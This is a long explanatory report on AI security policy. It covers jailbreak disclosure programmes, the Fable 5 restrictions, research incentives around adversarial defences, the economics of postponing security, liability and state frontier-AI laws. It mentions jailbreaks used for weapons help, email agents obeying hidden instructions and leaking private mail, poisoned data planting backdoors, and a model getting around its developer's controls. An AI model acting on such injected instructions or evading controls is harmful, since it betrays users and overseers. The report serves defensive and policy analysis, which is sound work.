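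Amazon's finding would probably also be CJS-0 under this rule, if Anthropic's tests correctly showed that other models could do the same work. That may well be correct, but Anthropic wrote the rule after losing its best model for 18 days over that finding, and governments should examine the rule with this in mind. The rule also compares a jailbreak only with what is already available. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability and equally weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers have, so its score falls even though the danger to the public has grown.

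Anthropic also opened a new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave contrast it with the company's programme for biological and similar weapons:

| | Biological, chemical and similar weapons | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Researchers the company accepts | Anyone |
| Confidentiality agreement | Required | None |
| Publication | Only with Anthropic's consent | Allowed once the timing is agreed |
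| Telling other developers | Unclear | Allowed |
| Payment | Yes | No |

They attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had intervened over cyberattacks but not over biology. Shevlane and Dafoe's factors suggest another explanation. If a jailbroken model reveals a flaw in a program, the program's maker can patch it, but there is no equivalent fix for people's vulnerability to a new pathogen. That would justify stricter secrecy about biological methods, but not forbidding researchers to say that they found a weakness and that Anthropic has fixed it.

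### Disclosure without a patch

The main objection to treating jailbreaks like software flaws is that they often can't be patched. An engineer can fix a buffer overflow by correcting the line of code that causes it, but no single line causes a jailbreak. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter, but a slightly different attack may still work.

Google's policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, excludes jailbreaks on the grounds that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing jailbreaks completely may be impossible. Google has also argued that fixing such problems takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers that people report bad answers with the buttons in its products.

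The point about the user's own session makes sense for ordinary security, where the usual worry is that one customer can harm another. It also makes sense when a user tricks a chatbot into being rude. It fails when the chatbot's answer helps the user attack someone outside the session.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that fixes don't have to take long, because some techniques let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. They also tried Google's buttons for marking an answer as unsafe, but the buttons gave them no way to explain the method that produced the answer, and Google sent no acknowledgement. Engineers most need to know the method, because one method can produce thousands of bad answers.

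The Fable 5 case partly supports their reply. While the controls were in force, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, not to adaptive attacks, and Anthropic thinks that making any model fully resistant is probably impossible.

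Few companies rely on this objection in practice. When Piao and colleagues collected the reasons companies gave for excluding AI flaws, only two companies said they couldn't patch the flaws. Eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said researchers couldn't reproduce the problem reliably. A company can address most of these objections with clearer rules, such as OpenAI's requirement that an injection work half the time.

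Security specialists have also used coordinated disclosure for flaws that, like jailbreaking, they couldn't fully fix. In June 2017 a Google researcher told chip makers about the processor flaw Spectre. Removing it completely would have meant replacing the processors, which CERT/CC at first recommended. The companies instead spent about seven months preparing partial protections for browsers and operating systems, and the flaw received CVE numbers when it became public in January 2018. Researchers have been finding variants ever since.

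Anthropic's draft scale is consistent with that practice. It lets the assessor raise a jailbreak's severity if there is no near-term fix, whereas OpenAI rewards problems outside its listed categories only if there are specific steps towards a fix. Anthropic's approach is better for dangerous flaws, because a company that can't repair a model can still watch for the attack, restrict who uses the model or switch off the feature involved, but only if someone reports the flaw.

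The lack of a patch weakens the case for publishing everything at a deadline. Customers can use full details of a software flaw that is still unpatched after 45 days to protect themselves, for instance by disconnecting the program, but full details of an unpatched jailbreak for weapons instructions would help almost nobody except people who want the instructions. A researcher could instead publish which models are affected, how serious the jailbreak is and how long the developer has known, while withholding the prompts. That would keep pressure on the developer without giving attackers the method.

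Flaws are even harder to fix in models that anyone can download. A developer can add a filter to a model on its own servers, but it can't change the copies on other people's computers. Honest users may install a safer version if they hear of a problem, but someone who wants the dangerous answers will keep the old one. The most important decision about these models therefore comes before release, as it did with GPT-2.

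## What machine learning research rewards

Academic researchers do much of the work of finding flaws in machine learning, and their careers depend on publishing papers. One explanation for the slow spread of security practices is that publishing rewards researchers more for proposing a defence than for refuting one. Researchers compare methods by their average scores on shared benchmarks, and reviewers favour new methods. A claim of security has no comparable score, so a designer can publish a defence after testing it lightly. Anyone who refutes it has to do more work, publishes later and gets less credit. Counts of papers support some of this explanation, but other parts rest only on what researchers say about their own field.

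### Average scores and new methods

The evidence is strongest that machine learning research rewards benchmark performance. To study which values machine learning papers appeal to, Abeba Birhane and colleagues annotated more than 3,500 sentences by hand from 100 highly cited papers at the conferences NeurIPS and ICML, according to Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that performance was the most common value, appearing in 87% of the papers. Novelty was also among the most common.

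Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, searched 226,600 abstracts for ten values. Computer vision papers stressed performance, novelty and generalisability (working on many tasks). Papers on operating systems also stressed performance, so this emphasis isn't unique to machine learning. Security was not one of the ten values, although one category included privacy.

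Both studies show what authors advertise, so what reviewers want has to be inferred from that or taken from testimony. In the TechTalks article *Machine learning security needs new perspectives and incentives*, Yigitcan Kaya, then a doctoral student at the University of Maryland, said that reviewers check whether a method was tested on suitable benchmarks. He also said that researchers who admit their solution will never be used in practice risk rejection.

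Benchmarks of ordinary inputs can miss security weaknesses, as Kaya's own work shows. In 2019 he published a way to cut a neural network's average computation by up to half by letting it stop early on easy inputs. Two years later he and his colleagues presented DeepSloth, an attack that alters inputs so that the network hardly ever stops early. The attack removed 90% to 100% of the benefit. Kaya found no effort to examine this risk in papers proposing similar designs.

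### Why careless tests can score higher

Researchers do have a score for security, since RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under attack. Evtimov and colleagues describe competitions in which attackers earn points for lowering this accuracy and defenders earn points for keeping it high. But the re-tests of defences showed that weak attacks inflate the score, so designers who test their defences carelessly can score higher than careful ones.

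Suppose the best possible attack would leave defence A with 40% accuracy and defence B with 10%. A's designers attack it for months and report 42%. B's designers run a weak attack for an afternoon and report 60%, so B looks better. Accuracy without an attack does not depend on the tester's effort in this way, because every test on the same pictures gives the same number. Using a standard attack such as AutoAttack reduces this problem but does not remove it.

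Some security claims are not quantified. In *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) describe InstaHide, a method meant to keep training data private. In 2020 Carlini complained that its designers never defined "private", so nobody could say what would count as breaking it. InstaHide had nevertheless won second place in the Bell Labs Prize.

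### What a refutation earns

Refutations often arrive after a paper has been rewarded. In 2022 ICML gave an Outstanding Paper award to a paper claiming that a technique called dataset condensation protected privacy. Carlini and two colleagues replied that the technique protected privacy no better than a naive baseline, and that DP-SGD, by then six years old, beat it. They also found that the paper's proof relied on an assumption stronger than its conclusion. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the largest machine learning conferences generally can't attach a correction to a published paper or force anyone to withdraw one.

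Peer review is unlikely to catch such mistakes. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, about ten times as many as a decade earlier. Reviewers have only a few weeks, and demonstrating a deep flaw usually takes longer.

The claim that refutations earn less credit has weaker support. Schaeffer's group compares a well-known paper on adversarial examples with a published critique that has 2% as many citations. This is only one pair, and the critique appeared in Distill, an online journal with less visibility than the major conferences. The group also mentions a researcher who found that a new training method had been compared with a badly tuned rival, but reported this only on Twitter because he thought the field wouldn't value a paper about it. The group acknowledges relying partly on anecdotes, and its members wrote several of the critiques they cite.

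However, the main conferences have accepted critiques and even given them awards, and Athalye's re-test appeared at ICML. Like the other best-known re-tests, it covered many defences at once. If a critique of many papers brings much more recognition than a critique of one, researchers have a reason to wait until weak defences have accumulated.

Conferences can change these incentives. NeurIPS once said it offered too little incentive to work on datasets and benchmarks, and created a separate track for them. Schaeffer and colleagues want a similar track for refutations, with a chance for the original authors to respond. That safeguard is reasonable, since one team announced that a defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" wasn't robust, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims.

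### Attackers in papers and attackers in practice

Papers at security conferences can help show whether the problem is limited to machine learning conferences. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) surveyed the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. From all 1,549 papers, the researchers picked out 131 by session, title or abstract, then read these and kept the 88 that dealt with attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Two of the researchers reviewed each paper independently before comparing notes.

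Of the 88 papers, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% used images and 80% ran their experiments on "benchmarks". The "benchmarks" figure includes every paper whose authors attacked a model they had built themselves, and some of those models used private data. Only about a fifth of the papers tested a system or model in real use.

The habits of benchmark research had therefore reached security conferences too. But 72% of the papers there focused on attacks, so attacks were not a poor career choice. Apruzzese and colleagues suggest that people consider attacks more novel than defences. Inventing an attack is different from refuting a published defence, though, so this doesn't settle how well researchers are rewarded for refutations. The papers were becoming more realistic. The share using images fell from over 75% in 2019 to about half in 2021, and the share measuring the cost of an attack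 or defence rose from under 30% to over 60%.

The group compared these papers with practice. At Facebook, a spammer has to get past four layers of defence. The first looks for automated activity, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour. Only the fourth relies mainly on the kind of content classifier that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer blocked them. Many published attacks also require sending many queries in a short time, which the first layer stops.

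The researchers also looked for adversarial examples among phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 a commercial detector could not confidently classify 9,174 pages. They reviewed about 4,600 of these before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple tricks that didn't require gradients, such as blurring a logo, cropping it, or leaving out the company's name.

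Contests gave similar results. In one, four teams altered ten phishing pages so that all ten got past seven detectors. Researchers often measure the effort an attack takes by the number of queries, and the winning team used 320 while the third-placed entrant used 608. But the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, while the two-person winning team finished on day 42. In a malware contest, the winner got past every detector by hiding each malicious program inside another program.

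Apruzzese's group draws four conclusions about what the field must do:

- Threat models must state what the attacker can see and do for every component of a system.
- They must also include the costs to both attacker and defender, including people's time and expertise.
- Companies and academics must work together, for example through bug bounties with clear rules for researchers.
- Researchers must be able to release their code in a "just culture", where others treat mistakes as something to learn from and don't punish people for them.

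The paper's title overstates its evidence. The group examined only phishing pages that the detector classified with low confidence, so it would have missed an attack that made the detector misclassify a page with high confidence. The group also acknowledges that nobody can be certain how an attacker made a given page. Four of the six researchers worked for companies, including Facebook's owner, Meta, and the cases depend on what companies were willing to share. But the evidence does support the narrower point that attackers often succeed without gradients, so a defence against gradient attacks alone leaves easier attacks possible.

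### How separate the communities are

Machine learning researchers can't learn from security work they never encounter. Direct counts of citations between the two fields are hard to find, except in small cases such as the reference lists of the first deep learning papers on adversarial examples and the red-teaming papers that Sinha's group compared. Larger studies cover neighbouring fields.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied co-authorship in AI safety, which they associate with robustness, control and catastrophic risk, and AI ethics, which deals with fairness, accountability and present harms. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations were within the same field. A chain of at most five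 co-authorships connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the researchers assigned the safety and ethics labels at random.

The 83.1% figure probably overstates the divide, because 51% of these authors used keywords from both fields in their papers. Roytburg and Miller also stress how few people connect the two fields, with the best-connected 1% of authors lying on 58% of the shortest paths between them. But that share was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of this concentration has little to do with the split between safety and ethics. Co-authorship doesn't measure reading, since people can cite researchers they would never write with.

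Machine learning researchers may also miss older security work because of its age. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) examined citations in papers on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Of these citations, 62.2% were to work less than two years old, compared with 46.8% in papers on automatic evaluation metrics, an older subject. A young field has less old work of its own to cite, so the gap doesn't prove that researchers neglect older work. But a researcher who reads mainly the last two years of papers is unlikely to come across attacks on spam filters from 2005.

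### Open code and open weights

Machine learning researchers often publish their code, and many also publish trained models. They have some reason to expect credit for doing so. *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) found that machine learning papers received more citations if their code was public or if others could reproduce their results. The sample is limited because many of its papers reflected one researcher's interests. Openness also may not be the cause of the extra citations, since better researchers may be more likely to share code.

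Security specialists also favour open designs, as long as a replaceable key stays secret. A published model has no such key. Anyone who downloads it can compute gradients and practise an attack as often as they like, without the owner noticing. If the model stays on the owner's servers, the owner can at least watch for suspicious queries and block them.

Secrecy gives only partial protection, though. Kaya's group used a substitute model to attack a network it couldn't see, and still slowed that network by 20% to 50%. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. In 2019 a leading security conference published DeepSec, a platform for comparing attacks and defences. Its evaluation was flawed, and critics found some of the flaws because its designers had released the code. In the sample Apruzzese's group studied, the share of papers with public code rose from about 25% in 2019 to 65% in 2021,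 so security researchers were moving towards the norm of openness. Some still have good reasons to withhold code or data, such as customers' privacy.

### Weak papers at security conferences

DeepSec and Sabre both passed review at a security conference, as have other flawed papers on machine learning. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from top security conferences that used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware, and found at least three of ten common mistakes in every paper. For example, if most attacks in a dataset come from one part of a network, a detector may learn to flag addresses from there without learning what an attack looks like.

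Language models brought new versions of the problem. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviewed 72 papers from security and software engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024, about half of them on the security or safety of language models themselves. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present. One pitfall is training on data that later appears in the test. Deliberately leaking 20% of the test data into training raised a detector's F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms) by about 0.08 to 0.11.

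Researchers can't always avoid these pitfalls, because AI companies often don't reveal what their models were trained on. The two reviews share three authors, so they aren't fully independent. Most of the mistakes concern data and statistics, which machine learning researchers generally know better than security researchers do. Security researchers who took up machine learning therefore had trouble with its methods, much as machine learning researchers did with attackers.

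Research on simplified attackers was still useful. Evtimov and colleagues think such attackers are a poor guide to real threats, but say the repeated cycles of attack and defence have given valuable insights into how models work. Kaya points out that training on adversarial examples may make models easier to interpret, even where it reduces accuracy too much to be a practical defence. In a Twitter discussion that Apruzzese's group reprints, staff at the security company Sophos argued that the usual attacks on malware detectors wouldn't work for long against a real product. Battista Biggio, who had helped to develop such attacks, replied that he had wanted to show that some designs, such as neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than others. He had never expected to beat a complete antivirus system.

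## Why companies put off security

Companies that sell AI products have to decide how much to spend on security and when. Postponing that spending can be profitable even if managers understand the danger.

### Ross Anderson's economics

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecure systems at least as much on incentives as on technology. One example was cash-machine fraud. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, a customer who disputed a withdrawal had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. In the United States, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. American banks therefore bore the losses, which gave them a reason to spend their security money well. They spent less than the banks in the other countries and had much less fraud.

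Buyers also have trouble judging security. Ross Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof, in which a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000. Only the sellers know which is which. Buyers offer the average, $2,000, so owners of good cars refuse to sell. Once buyers notice this, the price falls to $1,000. A company that spends money on security its customers can't see is like the owner of a good car.

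Software often becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it costly to switch, so a company that gets ahead early may keep its lead for years. Ross Anderson therefore considered it perfectly rational to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Strict security can also slow a product's spread by making work harder for the outside programmers who build on it.

All three problems affect AI companies:

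| | The party able to fix a flaw doesn't bear its cost | Buyers can't judge security | Speed to market wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | A jailbreak that helps a fraudster mostly harms people who aren't customers | Customers can compare benchmark scores, but can't tell how a model would stand up to an adaptive attack | Programmers build on the first model that is good enough, and may avoid one whose filters block harmless requests |
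| Model hub | The engineer who loads a malicious file suffers the damage | A model with a backdoor can pass the same accuracy tests as a clean one | The hub with the most models attracts the most users, so it gains by making uploads easy |
| Firm building on a model | An email assistant that obeys hidden instructions may leak details about people who wrote to the user | A customer trying the assistant sees how well it answers ordinary mail, not hostile mail | A rival can launch sooner by leaving out the step where users approve each reply |

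Companies sometimes improve security despite these incentives. Hugging Face introduced a safer file format before any law required it, perhaps because users would leave a hub whose files kept infecting their computers. Public tests that attack several models under the same conditions also give buyers some of the information they lack.

### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, a firm that sells an email assistant could buy a defence for $300,000 a year. The defence would cut the yearly chance of a serious incident from 5% to 1%. An incident would cost the firm $2 million in refunds and lost business, and cost other people $10 million.

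| | Firm | Society, including the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one incident | $2 million | $12 million |
| Expected yearly loss without the defence | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected yearly loss with the defence | $20,000 | $120,000 |
| Yearly benefit of the defence | $80,000 | $480,000 |
| Benefit minus the $300,000 cost | −$220,000 | +$180,000 |

Each year that the firm postpones the defence, it gains $220,000 on average, while society loses $180,000. If the defence prevents four in five incidents however likely they are, it is worth buying for society once the yearly chance of an incident exceeds about 3%, but for the firm only above about 19%. A court or a law could close this gap by making the firm bear more of the damage. With a 5% chance of an incident, the firm would have to bear at least $7.5 million of the $12 million to recover the cost of the defence.

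Changing which company pays for a protection doesn't help if no company can provide it alone. Gekker and colleagues argue that AI companies face attacks from foreign states and can't handle them alone. They want governments to invest in protections that companies can't justify commercially. The experts they consulted ranked public-private partnerships sixth in importance.

Firms rarely know exactly how much safer a defence will make them, as the firm in the example does, and a manager who doubts that a defence will work has another reason to wait. Ross Anderson imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but has only a 1% chance of having found the attacker's bug. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs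 and 10%, but those numbers don't follow from its assumptions.)

### The case for waiting

Waiting was also reasonable if attacks on models were rare. To find out how common they were, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, collected anonymous questionnaires from 139 people who worked with machine learning, most of them in the United States and Europe. Twenty-four of them, or 17.3%, had seen someone get around an AI-based system or workflow. The researchers asked what had happened:

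| What people described | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Altered inputs that fooled a model | 3 |
| Poisoned training data | 2 |
| Data breaches, probably unrelated to machine learning | 6 |
| Ordinary attacks, such as hijacking computers to mine cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Too little detail to classify | 9 |

Only five people, or 3.6% of the sample, clearly described an attack on machine learning. Even that may be an overcount, because two of them reported self-driving cars that had misread images and doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the most detailed case of poisoning, a partner company's employees who were labelling training data felt threatened by automation and stalled or sabotaged the work.

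In one survey, about half of the participants thought an attack in the next 12 months was unlikely or very unlikely. Participants who dismissed data poisoning most often said that outsiders couldn't reach their training data. Organisations that had already suffered an incident tended to have more protective measures. This fits the idea that companies buy protection after an attack, although a single survey can't show whether the incidents or the measures came first.

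The survey is weak evidence about how often attacks succeed. Grosse and colleagues recruited volunteers through their own contacts and online groups. Fewer than a third of the participants claimed to know about attacks on machine learning, so some may not have noticed one. To check the answers, the researchers asked about an attack they had made up, in which training data deletes the model. Participants rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some were still very concerned about it. The 3.6% is a share of people, not of systems, and covers no fixed period.

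Strong defences for models are also expensive. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, a paper at the AI ethics conference AIES, argue that most companies don't need models trained to resist adversarial examples. Such training can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, and the resulting model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. If an attack costs the company as much as an ordinary mistake, and training costs nothing extra, the two kinds of model break even when

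z = A × p

Here A is the ordinary model's accuracy, p is the share of inputs that are attacks, and z is the accuracy lost by making the model robust. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the company should accept a loss of at most 0.95 percentage points. The most robust model on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard is about six points less accurate than the best ordinary one, so it would be worth using only if about 6% of inputs were attacks.

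The result depends heavily on how much an attack costs the victim. If each attack costs ten times as much as an ordinary mistake, the 95% model can lose about 8.7 points before robustness stops being worthwhile. Raff and colleagues therefore recommend robust models for some governments, banks and companies whose models other firms build on. They argue that other companies can usually make attacks harder by changing the system around the model. For example, fraudsters in China used stolen photos and deepfakes to fool a tax office's facial recognition system and obtained $77 million. The office could have made people register in person and given them cryptographic keys.

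Their argument is strongest for classifiers whose owners bear the losses from mistakes. But the calculation covers only the company's own losses, so it can't show that waiting is good for anyone else. They also used their own judgment to estimate how likely different attacks were, and rated poisoning by outsiders as unrealistic. That rating is hard to reconcile with how cheaply Carlini's group could have poisoned LAION-400M, or how few documents Souly's group needed to plant a backdoor.

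### Whether recent incidents change the calculation

Most of the eight case studies in Raff and colleagues' paper involve systems that classify something, such as malware, spam or faces. Attacks on AI agents are more harmful, because a fooled agent may send out a user's private mail rather than just give a wrong label. They are also more likely, because anyone who can email the user can try to fool the agent.

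Some incidents from 2025 and 2026 hurt people who had no dealings with the developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks, and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. Such incidents widen the gap in the illustrative calculation because they add to society's losses but cost the developer little unless customers, courts or governments respond.

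AI companies have had losses too, including the break-in at Hugging Face and the government's restrictions on Fable 5. Few companies would have included a government ban in their calculations before June 2026.

Nobody has a reliable count of attacks per system, so we can't use these cases to estimate how likely an attack is. But they do weaken the argument for waiting when a company develops the most capable models or gives agents access to private data. A shop that uses a model to sort customer reviews can still reasonably wait to buy a robust model. The advice to change the surrounding system also applies to agents, because no developer can yet sell a model that reliably ignores hidden instructions.

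### When a written record becomes evidence

Companies may also avoid investigating flaws because they fear lawsuits. Under US negligence law, people who suffer harm can claim compensation if a company failed to take reasonable care and the harm was foreseeable. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, warn that this liability could discourage developers from studying or documenting their models' risks, because the records might later help someone prove negligence.

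Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak, and an engineer writes in the company's records, "Serious. Fix next quarter." A month later a criminal uses the jailbreak to steal from someone, and the victim sues. If the victim's lawyers obtain the note, they can argue that the company knew of the danger and chose to wait. Without the note, they would have to show that the company should have known.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think this gives developers a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. As evidence that liability worries developers, they point out that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm, although it later retreated from that position. The testimony doesn't show that any company has ignored a report for legal reasons, and understaffing could also explain unanswered reports. Ignoring a report is also a poor legal strategy, because the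 researcher can still use their copy of the email as evidence.

Fear of lawsuits can also affect what companies promise. In *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), a lawyer at Hogan Lovells advises companies to be careful how they talk about their commitment to best practices. A company that promises thorough testing gives a court a standard to judge it by.

Avoiding good practices also has legal risks. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. Once most developers test their models against adaptive attacks, a developer that doesn't will find it harder to defend itself in court. Legislators could also remove the advantage of ignorance by requiring developers to investigate risks, or by making a record of the investigation count as evidence of care. Or they could hold even careful developers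 liable for certain harms, which would make it less useful to have no record.

Liability alone can't give companies enough reason to invest in security. A victim may never learn that a model was involved, lawsuits can take years, and a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to investigate and report. These laws mainly cover "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. The EU's AI Act covers more companies.

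| Law | Starts | Security practice it makes compulsory |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published plan for assessing catastrophic risks and protecting unreleased model weights, plus incident reports within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A similar plan, plus incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, but January 2028 for the plan and audits | A safety plan and a yearly independent audit |
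| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Adversarial testing, incident reporting and protection of the model against theft and tampering |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | December 2027 at the earliest | Measures against data poisoning and adversarial examples, where appropriate |

The California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's plan to cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the use of outside assessors, and the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its controls. The plan is in effect a written threat model, as safety teams use the term. The developer must also summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and give employees who work on these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously.

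The developer writes the plan itself, and a vague plan is hard to break. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its plan, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. None of the ten topics concerns training data or components from suppliers. The law also defines incidents narrowly. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer has to report it only if the theft leads to death or injury. The developer must give the public a way to contact it, but it doesn't have to answer someone who reports a jailbreak.

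New York legislators first passed a stricter bill than California's. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), it required reasonable safeguards and barred companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), replaced that text with duties close to California's. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the maximum fine rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and help pay for the office that supervises them.

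Both states exempt incident reports from public-records requests, which should make companies less afraid to write them. But the exemption doesn't necessarily keep a report out of court. Breaking the New York law doesn't by itself give victims a right to sue, though they can still sue for negligence under existing law.

Illinois will require the independent audits that California dropped. California's bill originally required them from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to answer objections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028 to check that they comply, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois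 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three.

Ross Anderson described the weakness of such audits in 2001. Under the Orange Book, the US government evaluated products that it would rely on itself. Later schemes let sellers choose and pay their evaluators, so sellers looked for the most lenient ones. Regulators could withdraw an evaluator's licence, but Anderson found that this threat had little effect. Illinois's audits could become lenient too unless auditors lose work for missing serious problems.

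### Insurers and large customers

The three state laws barely apply to model hubs or to most firms that build on someone else's model. Insurers and customers may have more influence over these companies. An insurer could charge a company more if it has no way to receive flaw reports or never retests its fixes. The company would pay the higher premium every year, whereas it might never be sued. But Van der Merwe and colleagues doubt that insurers can always monitor their customers well enough, and some catastrophic risks may be impossible to insure. In 2024 they found no public record of whether the leading developers had such insurance.

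Large customers can demand evidence of security before they buy. Shortly after New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, Peltz and Lawrence (2025) predicted in *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law* that the law would also affect companies outside its scope when customers checked their suppliers. Such checks would help with the used-car problem, in which buyers can't judge quality for themselves, because a bank can refuse to buy an email assistant until the seller shows how it held up against an adaptive attack. A shop that downloads a free model from a hub doesn't have this bargaining power.

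## What practitioners are taught about security

A company willing to pay for security still needs staff who know what to build. Several research groups have asked people who build machine learning systems what they know about attacks and how they defend against them. Many knew little, but most of those who did know about attacks had built no defences either, so ignorance can't fully explain the lack of defences.

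### What practitioners knew

*Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), an early study by a Microsoft team, drew on interviews with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organisations. Ten of the organisations worked in cybersecurity, yet only five of the 28 reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer about tools, 22 said they lacked the right ones. The paper's introduction gives this figure as 25 of 28, which Microsoft later repeated. Many of the security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch already resisted such attacks.

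Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) surveyed 83 practitioners online for *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, having excluded students from the 94 people who completed the survey. The researchers briefly explained four kinds of attack, and 24% of the participants had never heard of any of them. They also gave each person an awareness score from 0 to 1, and the median was 0.39. A score of 1 meant only that nobody else in the survey knew more, so the median doesn't show that awareness was low. The scores are more useful for comparing participants. People who had worked with machine learning for longer tended to know more about attacks, but people with higher degrees did not, nor did those who considered security important.

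Some practitioners had heard of an attack but misunderstood it. For *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (2022), Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues asked 15 people at small European companies to draw their systems and discuss how someone might attack them. The participants often confused attacks on models with ordinary break-ins. One thought an attacker would have to log in to the company's computer to find out whether a record was in the training data, but querying the model can be enough. Another, asked about backdoors in neural networks, talked about malicious Python modules, which are a real danger but not what the researchers meant. The participants also described whole systems, sometimes with several models in a row, while most academic researchers were studying one model by itself.

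Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers for *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*. Nearly half didn't know about attacks on machine learning, and only one had implemented a defence. One participant, whose company let customers query its models over the internet, believed that only an intruder deep inside the company's systems could use adversarial examples. Another invited colleagues to try any input they liked and promised a treat to anyone who broke the model. Mink's group thought such tests would miss sophisticated attacks. These tests might still catch the simple tricks that Apruzzese's group found on real phishing pages.

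### Small and self-selected samples

The newest of these studies needs the most caution. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals and reported that those with a security education were more concerned about attacks, but their data don't support this. Only one of the seven with a security education called security "extremely relevant" to machine learning, compared with three of the five without one.

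The statistical test is also wrong. To judge whether a pattern could be chance, the researchers should have added the probability of their result to the probabilities of every other result at least as unlikely. They used only the probability of their own result, 0.035. The full sum is about 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The other samples are small too, and each has its own bias:

| Study | Participants | How they came to take part | Likely effect |
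|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Staff of 28 organisations, none of them start-ups | Microsoft interviewed them, and 22 organisations were in security-sensitive fields | Probably better prepared than most |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 people, mostly working in Europe | They answered posts on social media, and the survey's introduction mentioned security | Probably more interested in security than most |
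| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 people at companies with fewer than 200 employees | The researchers contacted them directly, after two multinationals had refused | Says little about large companies |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 people on a freelancing site, aged 23 to 37 | They earned $89 for an interview, and the advertisement didn't mention security | Less skewed towards security, but young and mostly male |
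| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals in security or machine learning | They answered notices at a conference for women in cybersecurity and on a university's alumni site | Probably more familiar with security than most |

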